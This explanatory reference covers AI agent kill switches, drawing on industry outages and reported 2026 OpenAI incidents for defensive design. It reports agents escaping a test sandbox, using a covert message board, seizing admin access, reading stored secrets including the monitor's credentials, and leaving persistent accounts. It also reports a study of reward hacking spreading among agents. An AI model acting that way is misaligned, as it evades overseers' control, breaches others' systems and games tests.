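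However, the code on those machines already contained the fault that crashed them. It had gone through the full release process for sensor software, including internal use, early adopters and Microsoft's certification tests for drivers. It then ran on customers' computers for 142 days before the July 19 data first triggered the fault. Certification could not rule out such a crash, because the tests use the channel files that are current at the time and CrowdStrike changes those several times a day.

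A staged rollout thus tests only the parts of the code that the current data uses. Likewise, when engineers roll out halt code before an emergency, they test only the parts used by the halt messages they try.

Microsoft treats the two kinds of update differently in Defender for Endpoint, its rival to Falcon. Monthly software and driver updates spend weeks in testing before a gradual release. Detection updates can come several times a day and cannot go through the same process, according to Microsoft's *Use safe deployment practices to safeguard and manage your environment*. Microsoft therefore sends them only to user-mode components, outside the kernel, so an error is less likely to crash the computer and the machine can recover automatically. Microsoft still sends them to its own devices first, then to early-access customers and then gradually to everyone else.

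So data updates can roll out faster than code updates, provided that bad data can do only limited harm. Moving data out of the kernel helps limit the harm but isn't always enough. CrowdStrike points out that some faults in user-mode services can also crash a machine, and Cloudflare's bot file disrupted thousands of websites by crashing ordinary server software. The care an update needs depends more on how much it can break, and whether the damage remains after the update is withdrawn, than on whether it contains code.

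### What CrowdStrike changed

Several of the repairs do not delay an urgent update. By July 27, 2024, CrowdStrike's build tools compared the number of fields in every template type with the number of inputs, a check that would have exposed the mismatch before version 7.11 was released. On July 25, engineers added a bounds check to the interpreter to confirm that an input exists before the sensor tries to read it. This check would have prevented the July 19 file from crashing the computers. CrowdStrike also began testing each field with something other than a wildcard and testing every new template instance before release.

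The larger change was to release the content in stages. New content now goes to a canary and then through successive groups, which CrowdStrike calls rings, with a wait and a health check after each. SecurityWeek reported that Adam Meyers, a CrowdStrike vice president, described this process to a US House subcommittee. Outside experts had recommended much the same. Allie Mellen of the research firm Forrester told Cybersecurity Dive that CrowdStrike should deploy such content internally first, as it already did with sensor software. Merritt Baer, a security executive, told VentureBeat that releasing the update in increments would have made the outage "less catastrophic, if at all."

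Sending the update to a first group of computers, called a canary, would very likely have revealed the fault, because the file crashed computers soon after it arrived and without any unusual conditions. But the canary would have to be small, since one percent of the affected machines is 85,000 computers, and many of those would have needed repair by hand. When a rollback cannot undo the damage, the first group should be machines that the sender owns and can easily restore.

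The health check also has to treat it as a warning when a computer stops reporting. A crashed computer sends no error reports, so a check that only counts those could let the rollout continue. Steffen Schreier of the communications company Telesign told VentureBeat that designers should assume monitoring data may disappear just when they need it. Missing data is even harder to interpret after a halt, because agents that stopped correctly also stop reporting.

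By July 2025 CrowdStrike had automated the staged releases, according to its *One Year Later* (2025). The sensor could also detect when a computer was crashing repeatedly and automatically switch it to a safe mode. Microsoft was developing another remedy, quick machine recovery, which delivers repairs through a separate recovery system that starts when Windows cannot. According to Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025), it would be on by default for home computers, but administrators would decide whether to enable it at businesses, including those that suffered most in 2024.

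Microsoft also began to require gradual, monitored updates from the security companies in its partner program, and CrowdStrike says it has met the new standards. Arctic Wolf, another security vendor, applies its deployment rules to detection content and policy updates as well as software, according to its *Aurora Endpoint Security safe deployment practices*. Microsoft is building ways for security products to work outside the kernel, but CrowdStrike says it still needs kernel access because attackers operate there too.

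### How much delay the new system adds

Customers now have some control over when their computers receive content updates. According to CrowdStrike's *content_update_policy*, a guide for administrators, they can put a group of computers in early access or have it wait for general release, with an optional delay of up to 72 hours after that. They can also pause most kinds of content or pin them to a chosen version. They cannot pause content that CrowdStrike labels "system critical", but they can pin it, which has much the same effect. CrowdStrike's *Content Update Policies*, a reference for programmers, also lists override commands for pausing, allowing and reverting updates.

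A customer who adds no delay still waits for CrowdStrike's own rollout stages. Neither the guide nor the 2025 account gives the length of those stages, so the total delay is unclear. The guide's "rapid response" category covers lists of items to allow or block, so it is narrower than the Rapid Response Content of 2024.

A company that defers an update has to weigh the resulting gap in its security against the risk of an outage, as Dark Reading's *CrowdStrike Blames Crash on Buggy Security Content Update* points out. With a 72-hour delay, attackers could use a newly discovered technique for three days after CrowdStrike had learned to recognize it.

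CrowdStrike had more reason to rush the July 19 file than Cloudflare had to rush its 2019 firewall rule. The file targeted malicious named pipes that CrowdStrike had recently seen in common attack tools, according to its *Technical Details* (2024). The Stack reported that researchers had linked the file to a new attack tool released some days earlier. If they were right, the response had already taken days, and another hour would have added little. CrowdStrike described the release as part of regular operations, intended to gather information about possible new techniques. An hour-long canary test would have delayed that information by an hour, while the sensor's other detection methods kept working.

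Delay is easier to justify for security content than for a halt, because a company waiting for Falcon's newest patterns still has the older ones, while an operator waiting to halt the rest of a fleet may have no protection in the meantime.

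## Can a stop switch itself cause the damage?

On December 5, 2025, Cloudflare engineers used a kill switch to turn off an internal testing tool. The command reached every server within seconds and broke customer websites that accounted for about 28% of the company's web traffic. Visitors got error pages for about 25 minutes. The outage is the closest precedent for a defective halt because the command that caused it was meant to make servers stop doing something.

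### Turning off a tool that nobody needed

That week a critical vulnerability in React, a popular toolkit for building websites, had become public, and Cloudflare was adjusting its firewall to protect customers who used React. The firewall examines each request's contents in a memory buffer, which held 128 kilobytes. Next.js, a framework built on React, accepts requests of up to 1 megabyte by default, so the engineers began enlarging the buffer to that size.

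Cloudflare released this change gradually. During the rollout, it noticed that a tool for testing new firewall rules could not handle the larger buffer. Nobody needed the tool at the time and it had no effect on customers' traffic, so Cloudflare turned it off through the global configuration system, which does not release changes in stages. Cloudflare had put that system under review after the November outage but was still using it.

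The engineers rolled out the larger buffer, which affected customers' traffic, in stages, but sent the off switch, which seemed harmless, everywhere at once. Trying the switch on a few servers for ten minutes first would hardly have delayed the protection, because the buffer was still going out.

### A skipped rule and a missing result

Each firewall rule has a filter that selects requests and an action to apply to them, such as "block" or "log". The action "execute" makes the server run a second set of rules. Cloudflare ran its test rules this way, so turning off the testing tool meant applying the kill switch to an "execute" rule.

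When a request arrived, the server skipped the execute rule as planned and did not run the test rules. It then collected the results of all the rules. For any rule with the action "execute", the code filled in the results in a record that running the second set of rules should have created. The skipped rule still had the action "execute", but it had no such record. In Lua, the language this software uses, trying to look inside a missing record causes an error, so the visitor got an error page instead of the website.

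Checking whether the record existed would have prevented the outage. The mistake had gone unnoticed for many years because it mattered only when someone switched off an execute rule. A "block" or "log" rule has no second set of results to collect. On December 5, staff followed the standard procedure for the kill switch, which Cloudflare had used several times before to end incidents, but never on an execute rule.

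Hundreds of successful halts of simpler AI agents don't ensure that an operator can safely halt one that has handed work to sub-agents, just as CrowdStrike's past successes gave no assurance about a field it hadn't tested. The first time an operator halts such an agent, the program that collects the sub-agents' results might crash and take healthy agents down with it.

Automatic alerts reported the problem at 08:50 UTC, three minutes after the command. Engineers reversed the command at 09:11, and all traffic was back a minute later. As in November, Cloudflare's own security systems slowed the repair by keeping staff from their tools. Operators should be able to withdraw a halt without logging in through any system the halt can disable.

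### A backup that did not start

Emergency equipment can also fail to activate. On October 20, 2026, an underground cable fault cut the main power to a Google data center in the United Kingdom. Batteries kept the machines running for a few minutes, which should have been long enough for diesel generators to start automatically. The generators never started, and the disruption lasted more than six hours, according to Google Cloud's incident report.

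The site normally draws power from two lines. The week before, a routine generator test had revealed problems, and engineers had disconnected the second line for repairs. The controller that starts the generators measured voltage on the utility company's side of the open breaker, where the second line was still live. It therefore detected a normal supply and sent no start signal. A standby controller used the same logic and sensors, so it failed in the same way.

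The staff tried to switch to another supply by remote control, but the controller blocked the command because of the same false reading. The manual route relied on the same part that had already caused the automatic one to go wrong. A second way of halting agents can fail like this if it uses the same list of running agents as the first, because neither will halt an agent missing from that list.

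### Are more kill switches a good idea?

After the November outage, Prince listed "more global kill switches for features" among Cloudflare's remedies. The December outage came 17 days later. The remedy may still be sound, because a kill switch had ended the 2019 outage within two minutes, and a working switch for the bot module might have shortened the November one.

Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) supports kill switches for a similar reason. Complex systems will always behave unexpectedly, and operators are better prepared if they can change more of a system while it runs. But each new switch, like any protective part, can fail in new ways. The article compares changing a live system to surgery, where acting is risky but the surgeon believes doing nothing is riskier.

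Lorin Hochstein, the reliability engineer who wrote the article, had made a related point in *A conjecture on why reliable systems fail* (2017). The conjecture covers major incidents that begin when someone tries to fix a smaller problem, as well as failures in protective parts.

Hochstein's three examples come from AWS. A 2017 outage of its S3 storage service involved an attempt to debug a slow billing system. In 2015, healthy DynamoDB database servers took themselves out of service under a procedure presumably meant to tolerate faults, which amounts to an automatic false halt. A 2012 storage outage involved a memory leak in a program that monitored server health.

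Cloudflare's December outage fits both halves of the conjecture, since engineers used a reliability feature to work around a minor problem. In February 2026, a configuration change disrupted a safety filter that supports all of Google's Gemini models, and customers got errors for almost two hours, according to Google Cloud.

These examples indicate where large failures tend to start in a reliable system. They cannot show whether the system would be safer without its protective parts, because a list of outages leaves out every time a switch worked. Cloudflare's kill switch, for example, had worked before without attracting such attention.

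Two outages in 17 days are also weak evidence that Cloudflare had become less reliable. Hochstein imagines 12 plane crashes that fall at random across 12 months of equal length. The chance that each month has exactly one is 12!/12¹², or about 1 in 18,600, so some clustering is almost certain. But this calculation assumes that the crashes are independent, and Cloudflare's two outages shared a cause, a system that sent changes to every server without testing them on a few first.

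Cloudflare was already working on that problem in December but had not finished. Gergely Orosz, in *The Pulse*, points out that a system for staging every configuration change can take months to build and slows each later change, which makes it a poor investment for many smaller companies. That objection is weaker for a halt system, because an operator could stage only the halt commands. By May 2026, Cloudflare had built Snapstone, a tool that can release control flags like the one from December in stages and reverse them automatically if a health check fails.

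### Google's red button

Six months before the Cloudflare outage, a kill switch helped Google Cloud recover from a failure. Google's full incident report, which its customer Ventrata reprinted in *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), describes both the failure and the recovery.

Google Cloud's Service Control component checks whether incoming requests have permission and stay within the customer's quota. On May 29, 2025, Google added a new kind of quota check and rolled out the code region by region. The rollout didn't expose the fault in the code, because the faulty part would run only after a certain kind of policy change and nobody made one during the rollout.

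On June 12, at about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time, a policy change with unintended blank fields entered the database and spread worldwide within seconds. Service Control crashed when it read the blank fields, and crashed again each time it restarted. The outage affected Spotify and some of Cloudflare's services, according to TechRadar's *We know what caused the recent massive Google Cloud outage* (2025).

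Google had released the new code with a "red button" that could turn off that part of the policy check. Engineers identified the cause within 10 minutes, had the button ready after about 25 minutes and finished rolling it out within 40. Service then began to recover, starting with the smaller regions.

In us-central1, one of the largest regions, so many copies of Service Control restarted together that they overloaded the database they all read. Programs normally avoid this with randomized exponential backoff, in which a program waits longer after each failed request and adds a random delay so that the copies do not all retry at once. Service Control did not implement this properly, so engineers had to limit how many copies could start at a time and send some of the load to other databases. Google (2025) reports that every other region had recovered by 12:48 and us-central1 by 13:49. Thousands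 of halted agents could cause a similar overload if they requested permission to resume in the same second.

Google's red button and Cloudflare's kill switch both made servers skip part of their work. The button worked and the kill switch failed, possibly because Google's engineers had built the button for one feature, while Cloudflare's staff applied a general switch to a type of rule nobody had tried it on. However, a single success does not prove that the button had no faults.

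The two companies also had different amounts to lose. Google's servers were already crashing in every region, so a defective button could have done little further harm. Cloudflare's network was healthy when its engineers used their switch. A fleet of agents that are all attacking other companies is like Google's case. A fleet in which three agents out of 10,000 are misbehaving and the rest are doing useful work is closer to Cloudflare's, and a defective global halt could do more damage there than the three agents.

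After the outage, Google planned to make Service Control fail open. Failing open is more reasonable for a quota check than for a halt check, because the worst result of a missed quota check is that some customers use more than their share. Google also decided to roll out globally shared data in steps, even where the business needs it to be consistent everywhere almost instantly.

### Knight Capital's eighth server

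Staged rollouts create their own danger because some machines temporarily run the new version while others run the old one. Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, lost more than $460 million after one of its servers missed an update, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

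Knight's order router, SMARS, split customers' stock orders into smaller ones and sent them to the markets. In July 2012 Knight was preparing it for a New York Stock Exchange program for small investors, which would start on August 1. The new code would replace an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but had left on its servers. The new code also reused Power Peg's flag, a yes-or-no marker attached to an order, so "yes" activated the new program's code on the new software but still activated Power Peg on the old software.

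Power Peg originally counted the shares traded and stopped when a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting function to another part of the software and did not retest Power Peg. After that change, Power Peg would keep sending orders for as long as it ran.

Starting on July 27, Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. Installing the code in stages could not reveal how the servers would handle the new program's orders, because the program had not started yet. Google's faulty quota check and the sensor code behind CrowdStrike's 2024 outage passed their staged rollouts for the same reason.

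On August 1, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but the eighth responded to the same flag by activating Power Peg. Over about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, covering 397 million shares in 154 stocks. The eventual loss averaged roughly $10 million per minute of trading.

Before the market opened at 9:30 that morning, Knight's systems sent staff 97 automatic emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

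Knight had no procedure for halting the router, so it kept sending orders while the staff looked for the fault. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. This rollback made the problem worse, because new orders still arrived with the flag set to "yes" and those servers now ran Power Peg as well.

Rolling back a faulty release is usually sensible, but Knight restored the old software while still using the flag with its new meaning. Disconnecting the router from the market would have stopped the unwanted trades whichever version each server was running. The SEC found that Knight's technicians needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges, according to NYU's case record, *Knight Capital Americas LLC*.

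### One command, two versions

An update to the halt software for AI agents could create the same problem. Suppose command 7 means "resume" in the old version and "stop" in the new one, and 9,000 of 10,000 agents have been updated. Sending command 7 would stop those 9,000 but restart any of the other 1,000 that an operator had already halted.

Designers can prevent this by never giving an old command a new meaning and by deleting unused code. Operators also need to know how many agents run each version before they rely on a new command. The SEC concluded that a simple second check of the installation could have revealed the server Knight had missed. Cloudflare's half-updated database caused a different problem in November 2025. The network kept failing and recovering, which misled the engineers.

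Yet in December 2025, running two versions of the server software limited the damage. The faulty code was in the older version, FL. The newer version, FL2, handled the skipped rule without an error, so customers already on it kept their service. Cloudflare credits Rust, the programming language FL2 is written in, whose strict rules prevent this type of mistake. But in November, FL2 had fared worse than FL.

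A second version helps only if it lacks the first one's fault and interprets the command the same way. A canary test for a halt command should therefore include every version in the fleet. If Cloudflare had tried its December command only on servers running FL2, the test would have passed.

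## Where does the time go when AI agents have to be stopped?

Trying a halt on a canary first adds seconds or minutes before the command reaches every agent. That delay matters less if the rest of the halt takes hours, and in most documented cases sending the command was one of the shortest parts.

### The five parts of a halt

The time it takes to halt AI agents is divided among five stages. Detection runs from the start of the trouble to the first alarm. Decision lasts until a person, or a rule written in advance, settles what to stop. Access is the time it takes to reach the controls and issue the command, and propagation is the time the command takes to reach the last machine. Confirmation lasts until the operator knows that everything meant to stop has stopped. Sending the command to a few machines first, called a canary, lengthens propagation.

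Outages divide into the same intervals, except that what has to be stopped is a faulty update, and recovery replaces confirmation. Some companies gave a single figure for several intervals. A dash marks an interval with no figure of its own.

| Case | Detection | Decision | Access | Propagation | Confirmation or recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare, July 2, 2019 | 3 min | 17 min | 5 min | 2 min (with recovery) | — |
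| CrowdStrike, July 19, 2024 | 78 min (with decision and access) | — | — | — | More than 10 days |
| Google Cloud, June 12, 2025 | 10 min (with decision) | — | About 15 min | About 15 min | Up to about 2 h 24 min |
| Cloudflare, November 18, 2025 | 3 min | 2 h 6 min | 53 min | — | 2 h 36 min |
| Cloudflare, December 5, 2025 | 3 min | 21 min (with access) | — | 1 min (with recovery) | — |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | 11.5 days | 5 h 34 min (with access) | — | — | 10 days |
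| OpenAI, September 20, 2026 | 12 min | About 2.5 h (with access and propagation) | — | — | — |

Cloudflare's faulty command of December 5, 2025, took full effect in about one minute, but 21 of the outage's 25 minutes passed between Cloudflare declaring an incident and reversing the command. Testing the reversal on a few servers for one minute first would have made the outage 4% longer.

Google Cloud is the exception, since its engineers spent about 15 of the first 40 minutes rolling out the red button. A halt signal spreads quickly only where a company has already built a fast route to its machines.

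### OpenAI's halt in July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents in one of OpenAI's internal security tests got out of their isolated environment and into the systems of outside companies. OpenAI had missed several earlier chances to stop them.

In late May, an internal team noticed cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using an improvised message board. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the first security incident in July did not know about the message board or understand its significance.

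On June 27, detection worked, but the decision about whether to stop the agents was wrong. A security tool raised an alarm about unusual network activity, and responders traced it to the test and saw that the agents were using a shared software store as a message board. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the on-call staff still advised that the run did not need to be stopped.

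A week later the agents' heavy activity crashed the software store. After discovering that the agents had gained administrator control of it, responders took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials. OpenAI resumed the security tests on July 7, before it understood what the agents had been doing, and early the next day agents reached the internet again.

The next alarm came at 12:03 UTC on July 19, and responders began stopping the active runs at 17:37. During those five and a half hours, the agents took over more of OpenAI's systems. At 14:43 they read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, including credentials for the security tool that had raised the alarm. At 16:48 an agent created a new administrator account. A slow halt can therefore give agents the means to resist being stopped, since they might be able to hide from a monitoring tool if they used its credentials to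 take control of it.

The shutdown itself took days:

- On July 20, OpenAI blocked the test from running at all.
- By July 23, staff had reported that every workload (any job that runs a model) in the main model's family was shut down.
- On July 25, the company stopped all training and use of the main model and of models derived from it. The July 23 report had apparently been incomplete or had covered fewer jobs.
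- On July 29, staff found and shut down a leftover copy, a saved version from the same family that had been handling little traffic.

The leftover copy shows why it is hard to confirm that every agent has stopped. An operator can check off every agent on a list and still miss one that was never listed.

Agents can also leave behind accounts and programs that remain after the agents are stopped. Early on July 20, responders removed 22 administrator accounts created by the agents and shut down six groups of programs the agents had started. The day before, agents running on a different model had used keys left over from earlier activity to regain administrator access, which stopping the original agents would not have prevented.

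### The 30-minute rules

After the incident, OpenAI expanded its use of AI models to monitor other models' actions and chains of thought, the reasoning they write out as they work. The system is meant to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour. These responders can end the experiment. They have 30 minutes to show that an alert is false, and if they can't, the company now expects them to pause whatever set it off.

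Forlini (2026) reported the same two limits in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. Together, the limits allow up to an hour between the first sign of trouble and the pause.

Under the second limit, a severe alert leads to a pause unless someone can show that it is false. Responders no longer have to judge whether the problem is serious enough to stop the run. On June 27 the alarm was real and staff understood much of what had caused it, but they did not think it was that serious. Had the rule applied to the July 19 alert, staff would have had to pause the test by 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the stored secrets.

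OpenAI is also building a system to terminate a test if the staff it pages do not respond within a short period, which would limit how long a decision can take. Other tools would let responders halt jobs by workload, type of agent or type of test. Responders would reach the runs sooner because they would not have to find each one separately.

These controls are expensive. Forlini reports that they add an average of 20% to the computing needed for some parts of training.

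OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But the company made this estimate after it knew what had happened and after its investigators had improved their monitors' ability to recognize this kind of behavior. An unfamiliar kind might take longer to detect. Forlini also cites research, some of it from Anthropic, which found that a model's chain of thought does not always accurately reflect its goals.

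### One automatic stop that failed and a newer one

OpenAI's stated goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". On September 2, 2026, it told two members of Congress that its engineers were building automated shutdown, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026). At that point, people still made the decision to shut down.

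*OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) describes an automatic stop that failed on September 20. An agent in training had reached the public internet and was sending questions to an outside chatbot. An alert fired 12 minutes after the first successful question, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. OpenAI expected the training run to stop automatically, but it kept going until staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

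Detection took 11.5 days in July but only 12 minutes in September, so most of the remaining delay came after the alarm. The 30-minute rule, if it covered this alert, should have ended the run about two hours sooner. An automatic stop can also cause delay if staff assume it has worked, so a person or a separate program has to check that the run has ended.

In November OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system for tracking and stopping research jobs. It halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop, according to OpenAI's *Control Room*. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), describes the steps. A monitoring model examines another model's reasoning and actions. Depending on the risk, it either alerts staff or pauses the job by sending the job's identification number to Control Room. The next time the job requests model output, the software running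 the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request.

For severe cases, this is a large step toward the automatic shutdown that OpenAI described in September. But 35 seconds is how long the system should take if it works, and OpenAI had also expected September's automatic stop to work. Like any halt that only refuses model calls, Control Room may not stop programs that an agent has already started.

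The 35-second delay comes from a cache, a temporary store of recent answers. To avoid checking every request with Control Room, the software reuses a recent "yes" for a short time, even if the answer has since changed to "no". OpenAI is trying to make the stop immediate.

Ordinary kill switches can accumulate much longer delays in the same way. *The Kill Switch With a Latency Budget Your Incident Never Met*, a software practitioner's article on tianpan.co, adds up the stages for a typical switch. Saving the new setting takes about 0.2 seconds, and copying it to regional databases takes one to three seconds. A cache in front of the databases may hold the old setting for up to a minute, the agent's software may check for new settings only once a minute, and a user's web page may add another minute. Each delay looks reasonable by itself, but in the worst case the command takes about three minutes.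 The article recommends measuring this time and writing it into the emergency instructions, so that staff know when to stop waiting and try something stronger.

### How much would a canary have added?

Agents had had internet access for more than 11 days when responders began stopping the July runs. A ten-minute canary would have added less than 0.1% to that period, or 3% to the time since the July 19 alarm. In September, it would have added about 6% to the time between the agent's first successful question and the end of the run. These figures support the view that a short canary adds relatively little delay when detection or decision is slow.

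That argument has two weaknesses. First, harm does not build up evenly. On July 19, the agents gained much of their control over OpenAI's systems in the last three hours before the halt, so they could gain far more from ten minutes at the end than from ten minutes at the start. Second, responders cannot recover the days they have already lost. Once they are ready to send the command, the importance of speed depends on how much harm each further minute will do, not on how long the agents have already been running.

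The argument also weakens as the other intervals shrink. Suppose a monitor detects an agent after 12 minutes, as in September, and Control Room stops it 35 seconds later. A ten-minute canary would lengthen the incident by about 80%, and a one-minute canary by 8%. Companies that automate detection and decision will need to run much faster canaries or test their halts beforehand.

### When the harm takes seconds

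Some harm is done before any halt signal could arrive. OpenAI describes a case in which a model found that its search programs were stuck and every command it gave was hanging. It then issued a single command that would have killed every program it had permission to kill on that machine, but the command did not execute. OpenAI rated the incident low-severity, and new safeguards had missed it. The same command on a machine that runs a hospital's records or a company's payments could do serious damage almost at once.

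A canary makes no difference in such a case, because even an instant global halt would come too late for that machine. The protection has to act before the command runs. OpenAI's coding product, Codex, has an "auto-review" mode in which a second model examines any action that needs special permission, then blocks it or asks the user. This mode stops one action at a time, so no halt signal has to propagate. In preliminary tests on records from the July incident, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions.

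Seconds matter more when harm is fast and repeated, as when Knight Capital lost roughly $10 million a minute for 45 minutes. If a fleet of agents did damage at that rate, halting it within 35 seconds would prevent most of the loss, and waiting ten minutes for a canary test of the halt would be very expensive.

The tianpan.co article argues that a feature has no kill switch if stopping it takes longer than the feature needs to do its damage. This is right for a single irreversible command but too strong for repeated damage. A switch that took three minutes to work would have prevented most of Knight Capital's losses.

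### Automatic triggers and false halts

An automatic trigger can act on a simple measurement, such as the number of actions an agent takes, its error rate or the money it spends in a session, or on the judgment of a monitoring model. Either way, nobody has to notice an alert, discuss it or log in. The decision interval almost disappears because people made the decision when they wrote the rule. The time needed to gain access disappears too if the trigger has its own connection to the controls. Such a trigger would have removed most of the delay after the alarm in both of OpenAI's incidents.

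Automation does not help with problems that the monitor doesn't detect. Anthropic tested its monitoring with 40 simulated attacks over ten trials. Axios reports that the monitoring never caught 20 of them and caught only eight every time. An automatic stop connected to such a monitor would have missed those 20 attacks, and so would responders who relied only on its alerts.

Making a monitor more sensitive usually catches more attacks but also produces more false alarms, and in a large fleet even rare errors add up. Suppose a monitor checks 10,000 agents once an hour and wrongly flags one check in 100,000. That is 240,000 checks and about 2.4 false alarms a day. If people spend 30 minutes reviewing each alarm, the reviews take a little over an hour a day and no agents need to stop. If each alarm automatically pauses one agent, the pauses have little effect on the fleet. But if each alarm triggers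 a global halt, false alarms stop all 10,000 agents more than twice a day.

Human review prevents some of these false halts, but people also miss real emergencies, as OpenAI's staff did on June 27. As a compromise, the 30-minute rule gives people time to recognize a false alarm but makes stopping the default if they remain unsure. This causes some unnecessary pauses but reduces missed emergencies. That tradeoff is reasonable for research, where an unnecessary pause usually wastes time and computing, but such a pause could do more harm to customers who depend on agents for urgent work.

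Control Room can also cause a halt without any alarm. It fails closed, so if it breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests for model output from the jobs it covers until service returns. This means agents can't easily escape by disabling the system, since that stops them too. But an ordinary fault in Control Room could stop all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs at once.

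A canary stage between an automatic trigger and a global halt would give staff a last chance to cancel a false alarm. However, one minute is very little time to do that, given that OpenAI allows its responders thirty minutes.

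## When does waiting for a canary cost more than it saves?

When engineers send a halt to a canary first, the other agents keep running and may do harm while the engineers watch. The test helps only if the halt is defective and the test reveals the defect. The rule below compares the harm from waiting with the harm the test prevents. It is this reference's own illustration, not an established formula, and its dollar figures are invented.

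### The rule

Let h(t) be the harm the whole fleet does per minute, t minutes after the halt is ready to send. The canary test lasts T minutes, and H is the total harm the fleet would do in that time. Let p be the chance that the halt is defective, d the chance that the canary reveals a defect if there is one, and C the damage if a defective halt reaches every agent.

If the canary is a share f of the fleet, those agents stop at once, but waiting for the test to finish lets the rest do (1 − f) × H of harm.

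Without a canary, the expected damage from a defect is p × C. With a canary, a defect that engineers catch does only f × C of damage, because it reaches only the canary, while a defect that they miss still does C. The expected damage is then p × (d × f × C + (1 − d) × C), so the canary reduces it by (1 − f) × p × d × C.

The factor (1 − f) appears in both the cost and the saving, so it cancels. Waiting pays when

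H < p × d × C

The canary's share of agents cancels out because a larger canary stops more agents early but also exposes more of them to a defect, in the same proportion. Its size still matters because a defect may not show up in a tiny canary.

The rule holds only under some strong assumptions:

- Harm is proportional to the number of agents running, and damage to the number that receive the defective halt.
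- A defective halt still stops the agents, and engineers can repair a defect as soon as they find it.
- The test never raises a false alarm.
- Harm and damage can be measured in the same unit.

C also leaves out the cost of a false halt, because a canary can hardly ever detect one.

### Steady harm and growing harm

Suppose a halt has a 1% chance of being defective, a defective halt would do $50 million of damage if it reached everyone, and a canary reveals 80% of defects. The canary then saves an expected 0.01 × 0.8 × $50 million, or $400,000. If the agents do a steady $10,000 of harm a minute, a five-minute canary costs $50,000, and waiting costs more than it saves only after 40 minutes.

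If the rate of harm starts at the same level but doubles every minute, the total after T minutes is $10,000 × (2^T − 1) / ln 2, where ln 2 is about 0.693. Five minutes of harm then costs about $447,000, and the break-even time drops from 40 minutes to about 4.8.

The table adds a case between these two, in which the rate rises by $10,000 each minute. It also shows what happens if the chance of a defect is ten times lower or higher.

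| Chance of a defect | Value of the canary | Break-even, steady harm | Break-even, rate rising by $10,000 each minute | Break-even, rate doubling each minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $40,000 | 4 min | 2 min | 1.9 min |
| 1% | $400,000 | 40 min | 8 min | 4.8 min |
| 10% | $4 million | 6 h 40 min | 27 min | 8.1 min |

A tenfold error in the estimated chance of a defect changes the break-even waiting time tenfold if harm is steady, but only by about three minutes if harm doubles every minute. Responders facing fast growth can therefore use rough estimates of p and C, but they need a good estimate of how quickly the harm is growing.

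Starting late also leaves less time for a canary. If the halt is ready five minutes later, the doubling harm has already reached $320,000 a minute and the break-even time falls to 54 seconds.

### How fast a worm has to be contained

Computer worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, are the best-studied case of harm that doubles. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) describes a worm that doubled every 8.5 seconds at first and infected more than 90% of vulnerable computers within 10 minutes. If the harm in the example doubled that fast, the $400,000 canary would stop being worthwhile after about 65 seconds.

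Also in 2003, Moore, Shannon and colleagues worked out in *Internet Quarantine* how quickly defenders would have to react to such outbreaks. They simulated Code Red, a worm that had infected almost 360,000 computers in fourteen hours in July 2001. Each infected computer tried ten random internet addresses a second. All the other computers began blocking the worm after a fixed reaction time, which covered detecting the infection, spreading the news and switching on the defense. The researchers counted a defense as fully effective if it kept infections to 1% of vulnerable computers after 24 hours.

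Blocking infected computers by address worked if the reaction took less than 20 minutes. Blocking any message that contained the worm's code worked within two hours, because a single description covered every copy. But against a worm that tried 1,000 addresses per second, even blocking by content had to take effect within about two minutes. If detection took 90 seconds of that, 30 seconds would be left for the canary and everything else.

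The team ran each simulation at least 100 times and judged the defenses by a bad case instead of the average. After four hours, an unchecked worm had infected 55% of vulnerable computers on average, but more than 80% in the worst 5% of runs. Anyone using the cost rule should also assume a pessimistic h(t), since a few chance events early on can put an outbreak well ahead of its average.

In a more realistic simulation, only the 100 largest networks blocked the worm, but they covered almost every path between vulnerable computers. Even when these networks reacted in under a second, a worm trying 100 addresses per second still infected at least 18% of the vulnerable computers. Skipping the canary gains little if the halt cannot reach every agent.

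### Does harm spread among AI agents?

Agents can pick up bad behavior from one another even when no software is copied. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. In one experiment, Vaid built networks of 256 agents in which each saw the previous work of six neighbors. Vaid planted one agent that cheated in every round and 64 that always worked honestly.

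Cheating rose from 11% of agents in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When the honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, cheating reached only 12%.

That growth roughly doubled the number every two rounds, but a round has no fixed length in minutes. The planted agent had only six neighbors, so it could not have directly influenced 11% of the network. None of the agents cheated when they moved on to a second problem. The network experiment used a single OpenAI model, and in Vaid's other experiments Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, so an operator can't assume that one fleet's growth rate applies to another.

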